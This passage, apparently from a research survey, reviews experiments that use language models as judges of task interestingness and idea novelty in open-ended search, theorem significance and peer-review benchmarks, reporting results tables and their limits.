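OMNI's judge affects how often an agent practices each task, so Zhang and colleagues measured its usefulness by counting the tasks the agent learned. They compared three ways of choosing tasks: uniform sampling, which gives every task the same chance; learning progress alone; and learning progress combined with the judge's verdicts. They ran the comparison in Crafter, in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball", and in the simulated kitchen where GPT-4 also proposed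 the tasks. The table gives medians over ten runs.

| Tasks | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | Learning progress and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting and 90 boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 interesting ones only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Simulated kitchen, no fixed list | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time, or 60% in the kitchen environment. The table leaves out Crafter's 1,023 overly hard tasks because the experiment treated every attempt at them as a failure.

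The Crafter result is good evidence that the judge helps learning, since success in the game does not depend on the judge's output. Agents trained with the judge also learned more of the boring tasks, roughly 68 against 46, although the rule almost never let them practice these. Presumably an agent that is good at collecting wood already has most of the skills it needs to collect seven pieces. In BabyAI the judge doubled the number of tasks learned, but the agents' average success rate across all tasks rose only from 0.59% to 0.75%.

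The kitchen result is harder to interpret. In the two methods without a judge, each task was a random sequence of up to ten object states for the agent to achieve, and most were too hard for it. GPT-4 was given information about what the agent could and could not yet do, and it proposed tasks such as slicing a potato. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from knowledge of what is feasible in a kitchen rather than of what is interesting.

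To test the language model's verdicts, Zhang and colleagues built an oracle, an idealized judge to replace it. In Crafter and BabyAI, agents learned almost equally well with either judge. The researchers compared the two at four points in training, and only one difference was statistically significant.

In Crafter, however, the researchers themselves decided which tasks were boring. They counted the original game's 15 non-survival tasks as interesting and numerical repeats of these as boring. In two further experiments, the boring tasks were compounds, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", or synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". The judge helped in both. But all three kinds are redundant by construction, and a reader can spot most of them from the wording. The worlds were familiar too, since people have written a great deal about Minecraft and kitchens. The near-tie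 with the oracle therefore shows that a language model can apply a sensible human idea of redundancy in a setting much like those in its training data. It doesn't show whether the model can judge tasks of a very different kind, or cases where people would disagree.

### What OMNI-EPIC produced

In OMNI-EPIC's longest run, Faldor and colleagues skipped training the robot and assumed it could learn every task, which let them reach 200 iterations. The three starting tasks contained no moving objects, but the system later generated moving platforms, buttons, levers and moving obstacles. Its tasks fell into groups about kicking balls, delivering objects and crossing difficult terrain.

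Some groups contained similar tasks. Several involved fetching an object and bringing it back, one outdoors, another through connected rooms within five minutes, and a third across two levels within three minutes. Faldor and colleagues regard these as interesting variations that could make an agent more adaptable. A skeptic might consider them closer to OMNI's silverware example, and the experiment included no independent raters. The run also assumed success, so it cannot show whether the robot could have learned the tasks.

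Five shorter runs included real training. In the one that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6. Failures influenced later proposals. After the robot failed to push a box onto a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing. The judge's second check rejected only 1 of the run's 23 tasks as uninteresting. That could mean that nearly all the generator's proposals were good, or that the check was too easy to pass. Telling which would require human ratings of the same 23 tasks.

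#### Diversity and progress

Faldor and colleagues measured diversity by turning each task and its code into an embedding, reducing the embeddings to two dimensions, and dividing that space into a grid of cells. A system that fills more cells has produced more varied tasks. They compared the full system with one version that lacked the archive and another that lacked the models of interestingness, running each three times. The full system filled significantly more cells than either of the other versions.

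With only three runs of each system, every run of the full system would beat every run of a control by chance one time in 20, even if the systems were equally good. The control without models of interestingness also lacked both the request that the generator propose interesting tasks and the second check on its proposals, so the comparison cannot show how much the judge contributed on its own. A check that rejected only 1 task in 23 may have contributed little. Filling more cells also shows only that the tasks differ, not that they are worth having.

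The second measure, ANNECS-OMNI, was also meant to capture worth. The original ANNECS, short for "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved", counts environments that are neither too easy nor too hard when created and that the system eventually solves. Faldor and colleagues added a third condition: a foundation model, shown the archive of solved tasks, must judge the new one interesting. Over five runs with real training, OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than both controls, and its count kept rising throughout. The researchers called this a new high watermark for the field.

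ANNECS-OMNI is circular as evidence about the judge, because a foundation model both guides the search and decides what counts as progress. Suppose foundation models arbitrarily favored tasks with buttons. A system without a judge that solved 100 tasks, 60 of them with buttons, would score 60, while a system that discarded every task without a button and also solved 100 would score 100. The measure would record a large improvement even though the preference has nothing to do with interest. ANNECS-OMNI can show that a system keeps producing tasks that a model judges interesting, which is an achievement for a search that might have stalled, but it can't show whether people would agree with the model.

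Faldor and colleagues asked fifty participants whether the robot had completed its tasks, but not whether the tasks were interesting. The participants' answers matched those of the automatic success detector 72.7% of the time. This suggests that the archive's record of which tasks the robot has learned, the main outside information available to the judge, contains a fair number of mistakes.

### Artificial life scored by an image model

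Asking a language model for a verdict is less practical when the artifact is a moving pattern. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* introduced a system called ASAL, which mainly uses CLIP, a model trained on images from the internet and their captions. According to *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), CLIP converts pictures and text into embeddings in the same space. ASAL can then measure how closely an image of a simulation matches a written description by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the simulation to raise this score. Matching a description is one of several objectives that ASAL builds from the embeddings.

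When the target is a written description, the score measures how closely the simulated creature resembles something a person has already put into words. The creature may be new, but a high score doesn't show whether it is interesting for any reason other than that resemblance.

This setup also resembles the fooling-image experiment, because evolution again searches for whatever a trained image network scores highly. Here the search cannot set each pixel freely, since the simulation's rules limit which images it can produce. That may rule out some misleading images, but not necessarily all. In the earlier experiment, the encoding that forced images into regular patterns made it easier to reach high confidence with unrecognizable pictures.

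### Where human and AI ratings part

The best evidence from people comes from a search for creative writing. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm as the fooling-image experiment, MAP-Elites, but with a language model as the judge. The algorithm kept an archive of texts arranged in a grid. In one experiment, the cells ran from romance to horror, and each held the best story found so far about a spy and a politician. One language model read some of the existing stories and wrote a new one. Another judged where the new story belonged on the grid and how good it was. The quality score depended on the probability the judge assigned to "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the text was good or on topic. A story entered the archive only if its cell was empty or it scored higher than the story already there.

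After the runs finished, six people rated 140 texts on a five-point scale without knowing which method had produced them. Each text received two ratings. The raters were authors of the paper and some of their colleagues, so they were not fully independent. They differed from each other by 0.9 points on average.

The judge agreed with a human rater on a text's category 73% of the time, as often as two raters agreed with each other. When both raters chose the same non-neutral category, the judge agreed with them 95% of the time.

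Quality was harder to judge. Human ratings generally rose with the judge's score, but the relationship disappeared for scores between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had produced phrasings that raised the score without improving the text. This range is narrow, but the search pushes texts towards it because the archive always replaces a text with a higher-scoring one.

The search also showed a larger advantage when the judge scored the stories than when people did. The judge scored it clearly above the alternatives, including repeatedly asking the model for stories with the same three handwritten examples in the prompt. Based on people's ratings, the search scored 0.772 on a combined measure of quality and variety, and repeated prompting scored 0.767. On quality alone, people rated repeated prompting higher, by 4.13 points to 3.90. The search had a clearer advantage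 over two other methods that built on their own output, which people gave 3.30 and 3.53 points for quality.

Another experiment bears more directly on distance from human writing. The search normally began with the three handwritten examples, but Bradley and colleagues also started it from texts that the model wrote without examples. The judge's combined score for quality and variety was similar either way, but in the human ratings average quality fell from 3.90 to 2.23 and the combined measure fell from 0.772 to 0.383. With a gentler way of altering the texts, quality fell less, from 3.80 to 2.80.

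Poorer starting material could explain the worse texts, but not why the judge missed the difference. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the search may have evolved texts outside the judge's usual range. The human-written examples seem to have kept the search near material that the judge could score meaningfully. These averages come from only a few sets of five texts each, and the models date from 2023, so newer judges may do better.

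Bradley and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with embeddings, scoring each text by its similarity to a description of what they wanted. The highest-scoring texts nearly repeated the description, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". In all four versions of the search they tested, people preferred the texts from the run with the language-model judge. The judge's flaws therefore have to be weighed against those of the alternatives, which can be easier to exploit.

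### Novelty filters in program search

Program search offers a cleaner test because the results are scored independently of the judge. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its performance on a fixed problem. Having a fixed goal makes program search less open-ended than OMNI-EPIC, but it also keeps an archive and has to avoid filling it with near-copies.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) filters new programs in two stages. The system first compares each new program's embedding with those of existing programs. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the program is meaningfully different. In a test on packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, rejecting programs by embedding similarity alone gave a substantial improvement over no filter. Adding the language-model judge gave only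 a marginal further gain.

The judge received only programs that the embeddings had already flagged as near-copies, and it could only save some of them from rejection. A program that looked different but reused an old idea would never have reached it, so the result does not show that the judge was bad at recognizing novelty.

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, tested similar filters more widely. They built 12 versions of a program search and ran them on five problems, with and without filters, using Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The filters generally made the output more varied but did not consistently improve the best result. The table shows the average best score on two of the problems, with 95% confidence intervals. Higher is better in both columns. Scores on the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through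 100 cities, are negative, so closer to zero is better.

| Filter | Traveling salesperson | Circle packing |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1,719 ± 16 | 2.44 ± 0.08 |
| Similarity above 0.95 | −1,777 ± 29 | 2.19 ± 0.38 |
| Similarity above 0.95, then judge | −1,744 ± 46 | 2.33 ± 0.23 |
| Similarity above 0.8 | −1,775 ± 17 | 2.34 ± 0.26 |
| Similarity above 0.8, then judge | −1,735 ± 37 | 2.26 ± 0.30 |

On the traveling salesperson problem, filtering by similarity alone made the results worse, and letting the judge restore some rejected programs seems to have undone part of the harm. On circle packing, results were better with the judge at one threshold and worse at the other. All the differences between results with and without the judge are within the margin of error.

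The two studies had different results on whether filtering near-copies helps, even on circle packing. One reason may be that they measured computation differently. Lange and colleagues counted the programs the system had to run, so a copy discarded before running did not count. Sakarvadia and colleagues gave each search a fixed budget of tokens, the units of text a language model processes, and writing a program used up part of that budget even if a filter then rejected it. The studies also used different models and search methods.

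Sakarvadia and colleagues offer another explanation for the inconsistent results. More variety can help a search move on from poor initial programs, but it can also divert the search from improving good ones. They found that the quality of the first 15 programs often predicted the final result. Using part of the budget to find a good starting program improved three established systems, including ShinkaEvolve, by 2% to 21%. A judge of novelty can therefore correctly identify a program as new and still steer the search in a less useful direction.

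### Human ratings over the course of a run

In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) had people rate the novelty of what a search produced. Their system evolves a population of small language models together with the tasks that test them. A judge compares each proposed task with the three most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it adds too little. They measured success by the share of benchmark questions that at least one evolved model could answer. Removing a single component, such as the judge's filter or the random changes to the models, typically lowered that share by about one percentage point or less.

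Three experts then rated 47 of the system's tasks and 49 from standard benchmarks. They considered 69% of the system's tasks unlike established benchmarks and 38% creative, compared with 10% and 6% of the benchmark tasks. The search had evidently moved some way from existing tests. But these ratings do not measure the judge's accuracy, because the experts compared tasks with benchmarks, whereas the judge compared them with the archive.

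Dai and colleagues report one set of figures for the whole sample, and Bradley and colleagues had people rate texts only from the end of each run. None of the studies described here had people rate artifacts from successive depths of an archive. Such ratings could show whether a judge's agreement with people declines as the search moves away from its starting point. About 150 rated artifacts from each stage would usually be enough to detect a drop in agreement from 80% early in a run to 65% later on.

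## Comparisons with what people have singled out

People seldom rate the output of an open-ended search, but they have left many records of what they valued in ordinary work. Mathematicians present some theorems as main results and others as lemmas, and reviewers score submitted papers for novelty. Researchers can compare a language model's judgments with these records without running a search, and the records contain thousands of decisions that people made for purposes other than testing a model. But humans produced nearly all of this work, so the comparisons mostly test the model on work similar to its training data.

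### Theorems that mathematicians single out

Gangloff used Mathlib, the main library of formalized mathematics for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The study covers 237,115 theorems that people wrote by hand, with three yes-or-no labels for each:

- Marked: the contributors who wrote the file list the theorem among its main results (3,205 theorems).
- Listed: one of four curated lists links to the theorem. They include a well-known list of 100 famous theorems and an undergraduate curriculum.
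- Named: the theorem's documentation calls it by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem (1,684 theorems).

The labels overlap very little, so a pattern common to all of them is unlikely to come from one group's habits.

The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. With the theorem's name removed, it rated how significant working mathematicians would consider each statement, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. Gangloff compared these ratings with a much simpler method based on 15 measurable features. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses and how improbable its wording is according to a language model. Others describe the proof, such as the longest chain of earlier results beneath it and the range of subfields it draws on. For each label, Gangloff fitted a logistic regression to these features and tested it on files not used for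 fitting.

The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen theorem with the label above a randomly chosen one without it from the same subfield. Random ranking would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

| Scored by | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest chain of earlier results, alone | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
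| All features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The judge did well, but a regression on 15 features did better. The comparison was uneven because the regression was trained on the labels and the judge was not, and because the judge was not given the proofs. When Gangloff gave it the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, the two methods tied on marked and named theorems, and the judge did better on listed ones, with an AUROC of 0.820 against 0.775. Adding the features to this judge still raised its AUROC by 0.014 to 0.041, so each method uses some information that the other lacks.

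Gangloff considered whether the judge led on the lists simply because it had memorized famous statements. If so, its lead should have been largest on the landmark lists and disappeared on the undergraduate curriculum. The judge should also have led on named theorems, which are well known almost by definition. But its lead was about the same on every list, and it did worse than the features on named theorems. Gangloff concluded that the judge has learned the canon, meaning the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks.

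This argument works by elimination, and remembering a famous theorem is hard to distinguish from knowing that it belongs to the canon. Either way, the judge's extra knowledge is about what mathematicians have done with the theorem rather than the theorem itself. A theorem that a program has just produced has no such history, so a judge inside a search may have little advantage over a list of simple measurements.

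The study also offers evidence on whether people share a single taste that a model could learn. Gangloff fitted one shared set of weights to all three labels and found that they kept 91% to 99% of the above-chance accuracy of weights fitted to each label separately. Individual authors had stable preferences of their own, but these were small. The shared weights gave higher scores to theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and rest on deep chains of earlier results. Even within mathematics, though, "singled out" can mean quite different things. The shared weights transferred well to a list of famous theorems in Metamath, another proof library, but did worse than chance (AUROC 0.416) on Metamath results with names that do not refer to a person, most of which are elementary laws such as the commutative law.

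### Papers newer than the judge

A judge might recognize a paper's main result because the paper was in its training data. To test this, Gangloff checked whether the judge could distinguish the results that authors state in the introductions of ordinary research papers from the other results in the same papers. One sample had papers from 2010 to 2018, and the other had 1,418 papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, well after the judge's release.

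The judge did slightly better on the newer papers, with an AUROC of 0.702 against 0.674 on the older ones, a gain of 0.027 before rounding. The features' AUROC rose by 0.064. Weights fitted on the older papers worked almost as well on the newer papers as weights fitted on the newer ones. Memory of the papers therefore doesn't explain the judge's success.

Gangloff attributes the gain to the data. The older papers came from a collection that omits any text stored in a separate file, so many proofs and cross-references are incomplete. This plausibly explains why the features improved. It explains the judge's gain less directly, because the judge read only the statements, although missing files may also have changed which results it had to compare. The gain shows that about a year's distance did not visibly hurt performance on this task, but it is not evidence that judges improve with distance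 in time.

Distance in time did lower accuracy in the citation test by Tong and colleagues, where the same model did worse on papers from 2025. Before training on citations, the four Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters were two to four points less accurate on the 2025 pairs, and after training they were seven to eight points less accurate. The newer Qwen3 models, released in 2025, showed no such drop, perhaps because their training data covered more recent topics.

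The difference between the tasks likely explains this. What makes a theorem the main result of a paper probably changes slowly, whereas citations depend partly on what is fashionable. A judge's knowledge would then go out of date about as fast as the standard changes, and so faster when it predicts citations.

### New definitions and close variants

An open-ended search has to judge new concepts as well as finished results. In Mathlib, the nearest equivalent to a new concept is a definition, which introduces a kind of object for later theorems to use. Contributors list 2,735 of the library's 43,306 handwritten definitions as main definitions. The judge's scores barely separated these from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.549. The features reached 0.609, and measures of how much later work used a definition reached 0.677. For theorems, by contrast, adding later use to the features did not improve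 the predictions.

Gangloff also tried to predict which of 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 would later be the most used. The features did not improve the prediction once the definitions' use at that date was known. A definition's value seems to come from what it makes possible, which is hard to predict from its form. Even later use predicted only moderately well which definitions were labelled as main, so the labels may be noisy and the judge's score may understate its ability.

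This is some of the closest evidence on whether a language model can tell a promising direction from a dead end. It supports Herrmann and Schmidhuber's doubt that one can, although the definitions come from well-explored mathematics. Gangloff suggests that a program should keep a new definition provisionally, try to state and prove results with it, and judge it by its use. By contrast, when OMNI-EPIC's judge finds a task uninteresting, the system discards it before the robot has tried it.

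The judge also had trouble with close variants of a theorem. For each of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, Qwen2.5-32B wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalizations and trivial rewordings. For example, a special case of the theorem that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers converges might cover only sequences between 0 and 1. Lean and an automated prover then removed variants that were malformed, that were equivalent to the original by definition, or that the prover could not prove.

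With the trivial rewordings excluded, the judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of groups, against 26% for a random choice. The features ranked it first in 62%, but most of their success came from information in the surrounding file, which had been written to lead up to the real theorem. After Gangloff removed that clue, the regression did not generalize to types of variant left out of its fitting data. When fitted without special cases, for instance, it ranked the special case above the real theorem 84% of the time.

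The judge's 45% is well above chance, and it may be an underestimate, because the same model wrote the variants and may favor its own text. Also, no mathematician had compared the variants with the original and rejected them, so some of the generalizations could be worth having. Still, a search makes this kind of choice constantly. For example, OMNI-EPIC has several tasks about fetching an object and bringing it back, which differ in much the same way as these variants. A judge can be fairly good at telling a major theorem from a routine lemma and much less reliable at choosing which of six similar statements to keep.

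### Ratings of problems and unfamiliar games

A record of past choices shows which items people picked, but not how strongly they felt or how much they disagreed. *A Matter of Interest* instead had 63 crowdworkers with college mathematics experience rate problems for interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. Each person rated ten of the 18 problems, after thinking about each one for at least a minute. Most of the problems came from American school competitions or were handwritten variants of competition problems. Twelve language models rated the same problems, 20 times each.

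When the researchers split the human raters into two random groups, the squared correlation between the groups' average ratings was 0.72. The best models' squared correlation with the human ratings was as high as 0.78, so they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But the study used only 18 problems, and they included "What is 28 + 13?", so some of the agreement may come from easy distinctions.

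The study compared the spread of individual ratings by measuring how far, on average, the ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Two groups of people differed by 9.5 points. Mistral 7B, an old and small model, differed from people by 12.4 points, and the other models by 15.6 to 21.9. Pooling the ratings of four models, three of them from Mistral, reduced the difference to 9.1. A search meant to represent a range of human tastes might therefore do better with several different judges than with the strongest single judge.

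The models' ratings of interest also closely tracked their ratings of difficulty. The squared correlation between the two was 0.47 for an average person, but about 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. A model that rates this way can agree with people when the harder problems are also the more interesting ones, but in a search it might keep approving tasks that are merely harder. The reasons behind the ratings differed too. The researchers asked 48 competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad how much various qualities, such as a simple and elegant statement, made a problem interesting. The competitors' answers covered the whole scale, but most models gave only one or two different answers to each question in 50 attempts.

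A model that agreed with people about these problems did not necessarily agree with them about problems that language models had written.

A judge may have seen many problems like those set in contests. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used less familiar material. It covered 121 two-player games on a grid, most of them never published before. Before playing each game, about 20 people per question judged its likely outcome and how much fun it would be.

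The question about the outcome has a correct answer under perfect play, which the researchers could estimate for 78 of the games. The squared correlation with that answer was 0.62 for people, 0.31 for GPT-4 answering directly, 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5. Agreement with people rose from GPT-4 to o3 and then fell for GPT-5, whose predictions were more accurate than people's. A strong model could therefore work out an answer that follows from unfamiliar rules. On fun, which has no such answer, reasoning models generally matched people better than other models did, but more advanced models were not consistently closer. The games were variants of tic-tac-toe, however, so they were new examples of a very old kind of game.

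### Novelty scores from peer review

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested judges on whether a research idea is novel, the question most often put to judges in research pipelines. They built the benchmark RINoBench from papers submitted to the ICLR conference in 2022 and 2023, whose reviewers had scored technical and empirical novelty. They kept only papers on which no two scores differed by more than one point, averaged the scores, and converted them to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A language model condensed each paper into a short description of its problem, aim and approach. After further checks, 1,381 ideas remained, each with about 25 related papers.

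Seven models read the ideas and the abstracts of the related papers, then gave each idea a score and a written justification. The main measure was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100. For each of the five possible scores, F1 combines how often a model is right when it gives that score with what share of the ideas deserving that score receive it. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the five F1 values, so a rare score counts as much as a common one.

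The best model, GPT-5, reached 17.2. None of the seven models correctly identified any idea as not novel, and they mostly gave 3s and 4s. Yet their justifications resembled the reviewers'. GPT-5 mentioned about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, and fewer than 1% of its own points lacked support in the texts. It also made about as many additional points as the reviewers had made in total, which makes it easier to cover theirs. Judging novelty requires not only listing the similarities and differences between an idea and earlier work but also deciding which of them matter.

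This failure has little to do with distance from the training data. The papers are about mainstream machine learning and were written several years before most of the models came out. Reviewers read the whole paper, but the judge sees only a short description, which makes its task harder. Schopf and Färber did not report how well a person would do with the description alone.

### The pull toward middling scores

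Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, repeated the test with six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. The best macro-F1 was 17.1, and most of the models almost never correctly identified an idea at either extreme. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in other subjects in which language models also avoided the ends of a scale when rating text.

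Schopf and colleagues argue that a model often has a better sense of an idea's novelty than its final score suggests. Their method tries to recover it in three steps:

1. The model compares the idea with related papers and reasons about its novelty, using verbal descriptions of the five levels without numbers.
2. When the reasoning ends, a program reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the network. A simple classifier, trained on 1,104 ideas with human scores, predicts the novelty level from it.
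3. The program inserts the predicted level into the model's text, and the model writes its justification.

With nine open models, this gave macro-F1 scores of 20.0 to 25.2, on average 22.3% higher than the best alternative for each model. The alternatives included several prompting methods and retraining part of the model on the same data. Most of the models also began to recognize some ideas at both extremes.

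As a baseline for these figures, the next table includes two judges that do not read the ideas. Their results were calculated from the distribution of scores in the benchmark's 277 test ideas. The last column gives the average distance from the human score.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random score from 1 to 5 | about 18.5 | 1.44 |
| Always 3 | 9.6 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 17.2 | 0.93 |
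| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, hidden state | 25.2 | 1.1 |

On macro-F1, the two best prompted models do slightly worse than random guessing, which, unlike the models, uses the whole scale. Their average error looks respectable, but so does the error from always answering 3, because most ideas lie near the middle. Schopf and colleagues prefer macro-F1 for this reason. Reading the hidden state beats chance by a small margin, but the exact figures are uncertain because only 15 test ideas are at the lowest level.

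Neither measure shows whether a judge ranks more novel ideas above less novel ones. A judge that gave every unoriginal idea a 3 and every original one a 4 would have a poor macro-F1 but still be very useful, because the threshold could be set between the two scores. If the judge also ranks ideas poorly, adjusting the scale won't help. In a search with a fixed threshold, the pull toward the middle makes a judge lenient. If 3 is enough to pass, a judge that gives mostly 3s and 4s accepts nearly everything. OMNI-EPIC's second check rejected only 1 task in 23, which would fit this pattern but could have other causes.

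The evidence that models hold a better hidden opinion also has another possible explanation. The classifier learned from human scores, so it may have found traces of topic or method that predict what ICLR reviewers like, even if the model formed no view of novelty. Schopf and colleagues report that the hidden state usually gives the best or nearly the best results when read at the end of the reasoning. But reading it at the first word already gives an average macro-F1 of about 20.0 across the nine models, compared with 22.3 at the end, so much of the useful signal was present before the model had compared anything in writing. The method also needs human scores for ideas of the same type, which would not be available in a search for unfamiliar types of ideas.

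### Past choices as a standard

All of these tests except the one on game outcomes treat human opinion as the correct answer, and recorded opinion has known distortions. Gangloff notes that people cite and name a result more often if its author is famous, that a curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to teach, and that a technical lemma can be cited often without interesting anyone. A theorem may also be unmarked because nobody noticed it. Gangloff replies that these distortions affect different labels, so a pattern found in all the labels is probably real. But reviewers and curators may share a preference for established subjects, and comparing their labels would not reveal it.

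*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) argues that citations don't tell a reviewer whether an idea is worth pursuing, because they accumulate over years and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. It proposes learning from where papers were published instead. Publication is decided closer to the time when reviewers judge the work, but it still reflects what a field was ready to accept.

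How researchers clean their data can add to the bias toward accepted work. Schopf and Färber removed papers on which reviewers disagreed, which were about 45% of the submissions they had collected. This makes the remaining scores more trustworthy, but unusual ideas may be the most likely to divide reviewers. If so, a judge could do well on the benchmark without being tested on the cases that matter most in a search for new ideas.

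When a model disagrees with people's recorded judgments, it may be wrong, or it may be right about something people missed. Collins and colleagues could tell which was true for the board games, because GPT-5 had moved away from people's answers and toward the correct ones. There is no correct answer to check against for how interesting a theorem is or how novel an idea is, and reviewers' scores don't show whether an idea worked when someone tried it.

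The record is least informative about kinds of artifact that people have never made, because nobody has had the chance to mark, cite or ignore them. A model that agrees closely with people about theorems and conference papers could still make either good or useless judgments about these artifacts. Gangloff recommends asking experts to rate matched pairs directly, in addition to studying past choices. For a new kind of artifact, the experts would first have to spend enough time with it to form an opinion, which might change as they learned what it could be used for.

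## Controlled tests on machine-written ideas

A judge in an automated research pipeline mostly sees model-written ideas, but the records described above are almost entirely about human work. Sternlicht and colleagues tested the same judges on both kinds of work. They changed one feature of the setup at a time to see how much a verdict depends on the idea and how much it depends on the way someone asks for it.

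### Labels from ICLR reviews

ICLR no longer publishes the novelty scores that Schopf and Färber relied on, so Sternlicht and colleagues took their labels from the text of the reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 read the reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions and copied out every passage in which a reviewer affirmed or disputed the originality of the contribution. Its instructions were to ignore general praise, complaints about missing citations, and remarks by reviewers who said they couldn't tell. Two groups of papers came out of this:

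- Novel: 154 accepted papers with average ratings in the top tenth of their research area. Most of each paper's reviewers praised its originality, and none disputed it.
- Less novel: 145 rejected papers with average ratings in the bottom tenth. Most of each paper's reviewers disputed its originality, and none praised it.

A doctoral student checked one passage from each of 50 papers without seeing Claude's classification, and agreed with it in 47 cases. The reviewer's remark concerned something missing from the abstract in only one of those 47. The judges read only abstracts, and this result suggests that they had most of what they needed. Before the test, Opus 4.6 removed experimental results from the abstracts, since a model that has only proposed an idea has no results to report.

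The human set compares the novel papers with the less novel ones. The generated set keeps the 154 novel papers but replaces the less novel ones with 154 ideas by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pairwise judging matches each novel paper with an idea from the same research area, giving 154 pairs in each set.

The six judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The standard prompt defined novelty and warned against crediting ideas that merely combine known methods. The judges used extended reasoning if the model had that setting, and did not search the literature. The researchers then varied the prompt, the amount of reasoning, the number of repeated calls and the format of the ideas, and tried supplying related papers.

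### One sentence about reviewers

Two of the alternative prompts were nearly identical. The reviewer prompt stated that reviewers for a leading AI conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. The plain prompt asked only which idea was novel. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each judge chose the novel paper, with ties counted as failures.

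| Judge | Human pairs: standard | Reviewer | Plain | Generated pairs: standard | Reviewer | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0 | 74.7 | 69.5 | 39.6 | 60.4 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2 | 75.3 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 92.2 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 57.8 | 86.4 | 100.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 86.4 | 72.7 | 63.0 | 79.2 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 79.2 | 76.0 | 81.8 | 76.0 |
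| GPT-5.4 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 76.0 | 77.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

Removing the sentence about reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points on generated pairs but by about 7 points on human pairs. A developer who tested GPT-5.4 only on human papers would have thought it fairly steady, and steadier than Opus 4.6, which lost 21 points on the human pairs. Newer models were not reliably steadier. GPT-5.2 lost about 6 points on generated pairs, far less than the later GPT-5.4.

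The tie rates show that these drops had different causes. A tie means that the judge's six calls, three with each idea shown first, split evenly. A judge that always chose the idea shown first would tie on every pair. With the plain prompt, Opus 4.6's ties on human pairs rose from 17 to 55, while its wrong choices fell from 16 to 10. GPT-5.4 instead chose the machine-written idea more often, preferring it on generated pairs 6 times with the reviewer prompt and 76 times with the plain one.

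Averaged over the configurations, all six judges tied more often on generated pairs than on human pairs. Sonnet 4.5 tied on 37% of generated pairs and 19% of human pairs, and Opus 4.5 on 19% and 10%. For the other four judges, the difference was at most about two percentage points. Repeated calls hid some of the judges' uncertainty. When the researchers called Opus 4.5 only once in each order, its tie rate on generated pairs under the standard prompt rose from 18% to 33%.

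It is unclear why one sentence matters so much. The reviewer prompt may lead a model to look for the idea that resembles an accepted paper. Only one idea in a generated pair comes from a real paper, so a judge could choose correctly by recognizing it, without assessing novelty. Opus 4.6's results fit this explanation. With the reviewer prompt, it was right on every generated pair but on only 79% of human pairs. Recognizing ideas from real papers would not help in a search where every candidate is machine-written.

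Sternlicht and colleagues checked whether the judges were reacting to differences in writing style. They had every idea rewritten as a short plan stating its purpose and mechanism, then repeated the test. The gap widened, and GPT-5.4 scored 90.3% on generated pairs with the reviewer prompt but 22.1% with the plain one. It also no longer appeared steady on human pairs, where it scored 24 points below its standard result with the plain prompt. The style of the abstracts therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a plan's content may still show that a machine devised it.

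### The assumed labels

No reviewer assessed the machine-written ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each idea was less novel than its paired paper, because the papers were among the best received at the conference and an older model wrote the ideas in a single pass. If some of the ideas were very original, a judge that preferred them would have been unfairly marked wrong.

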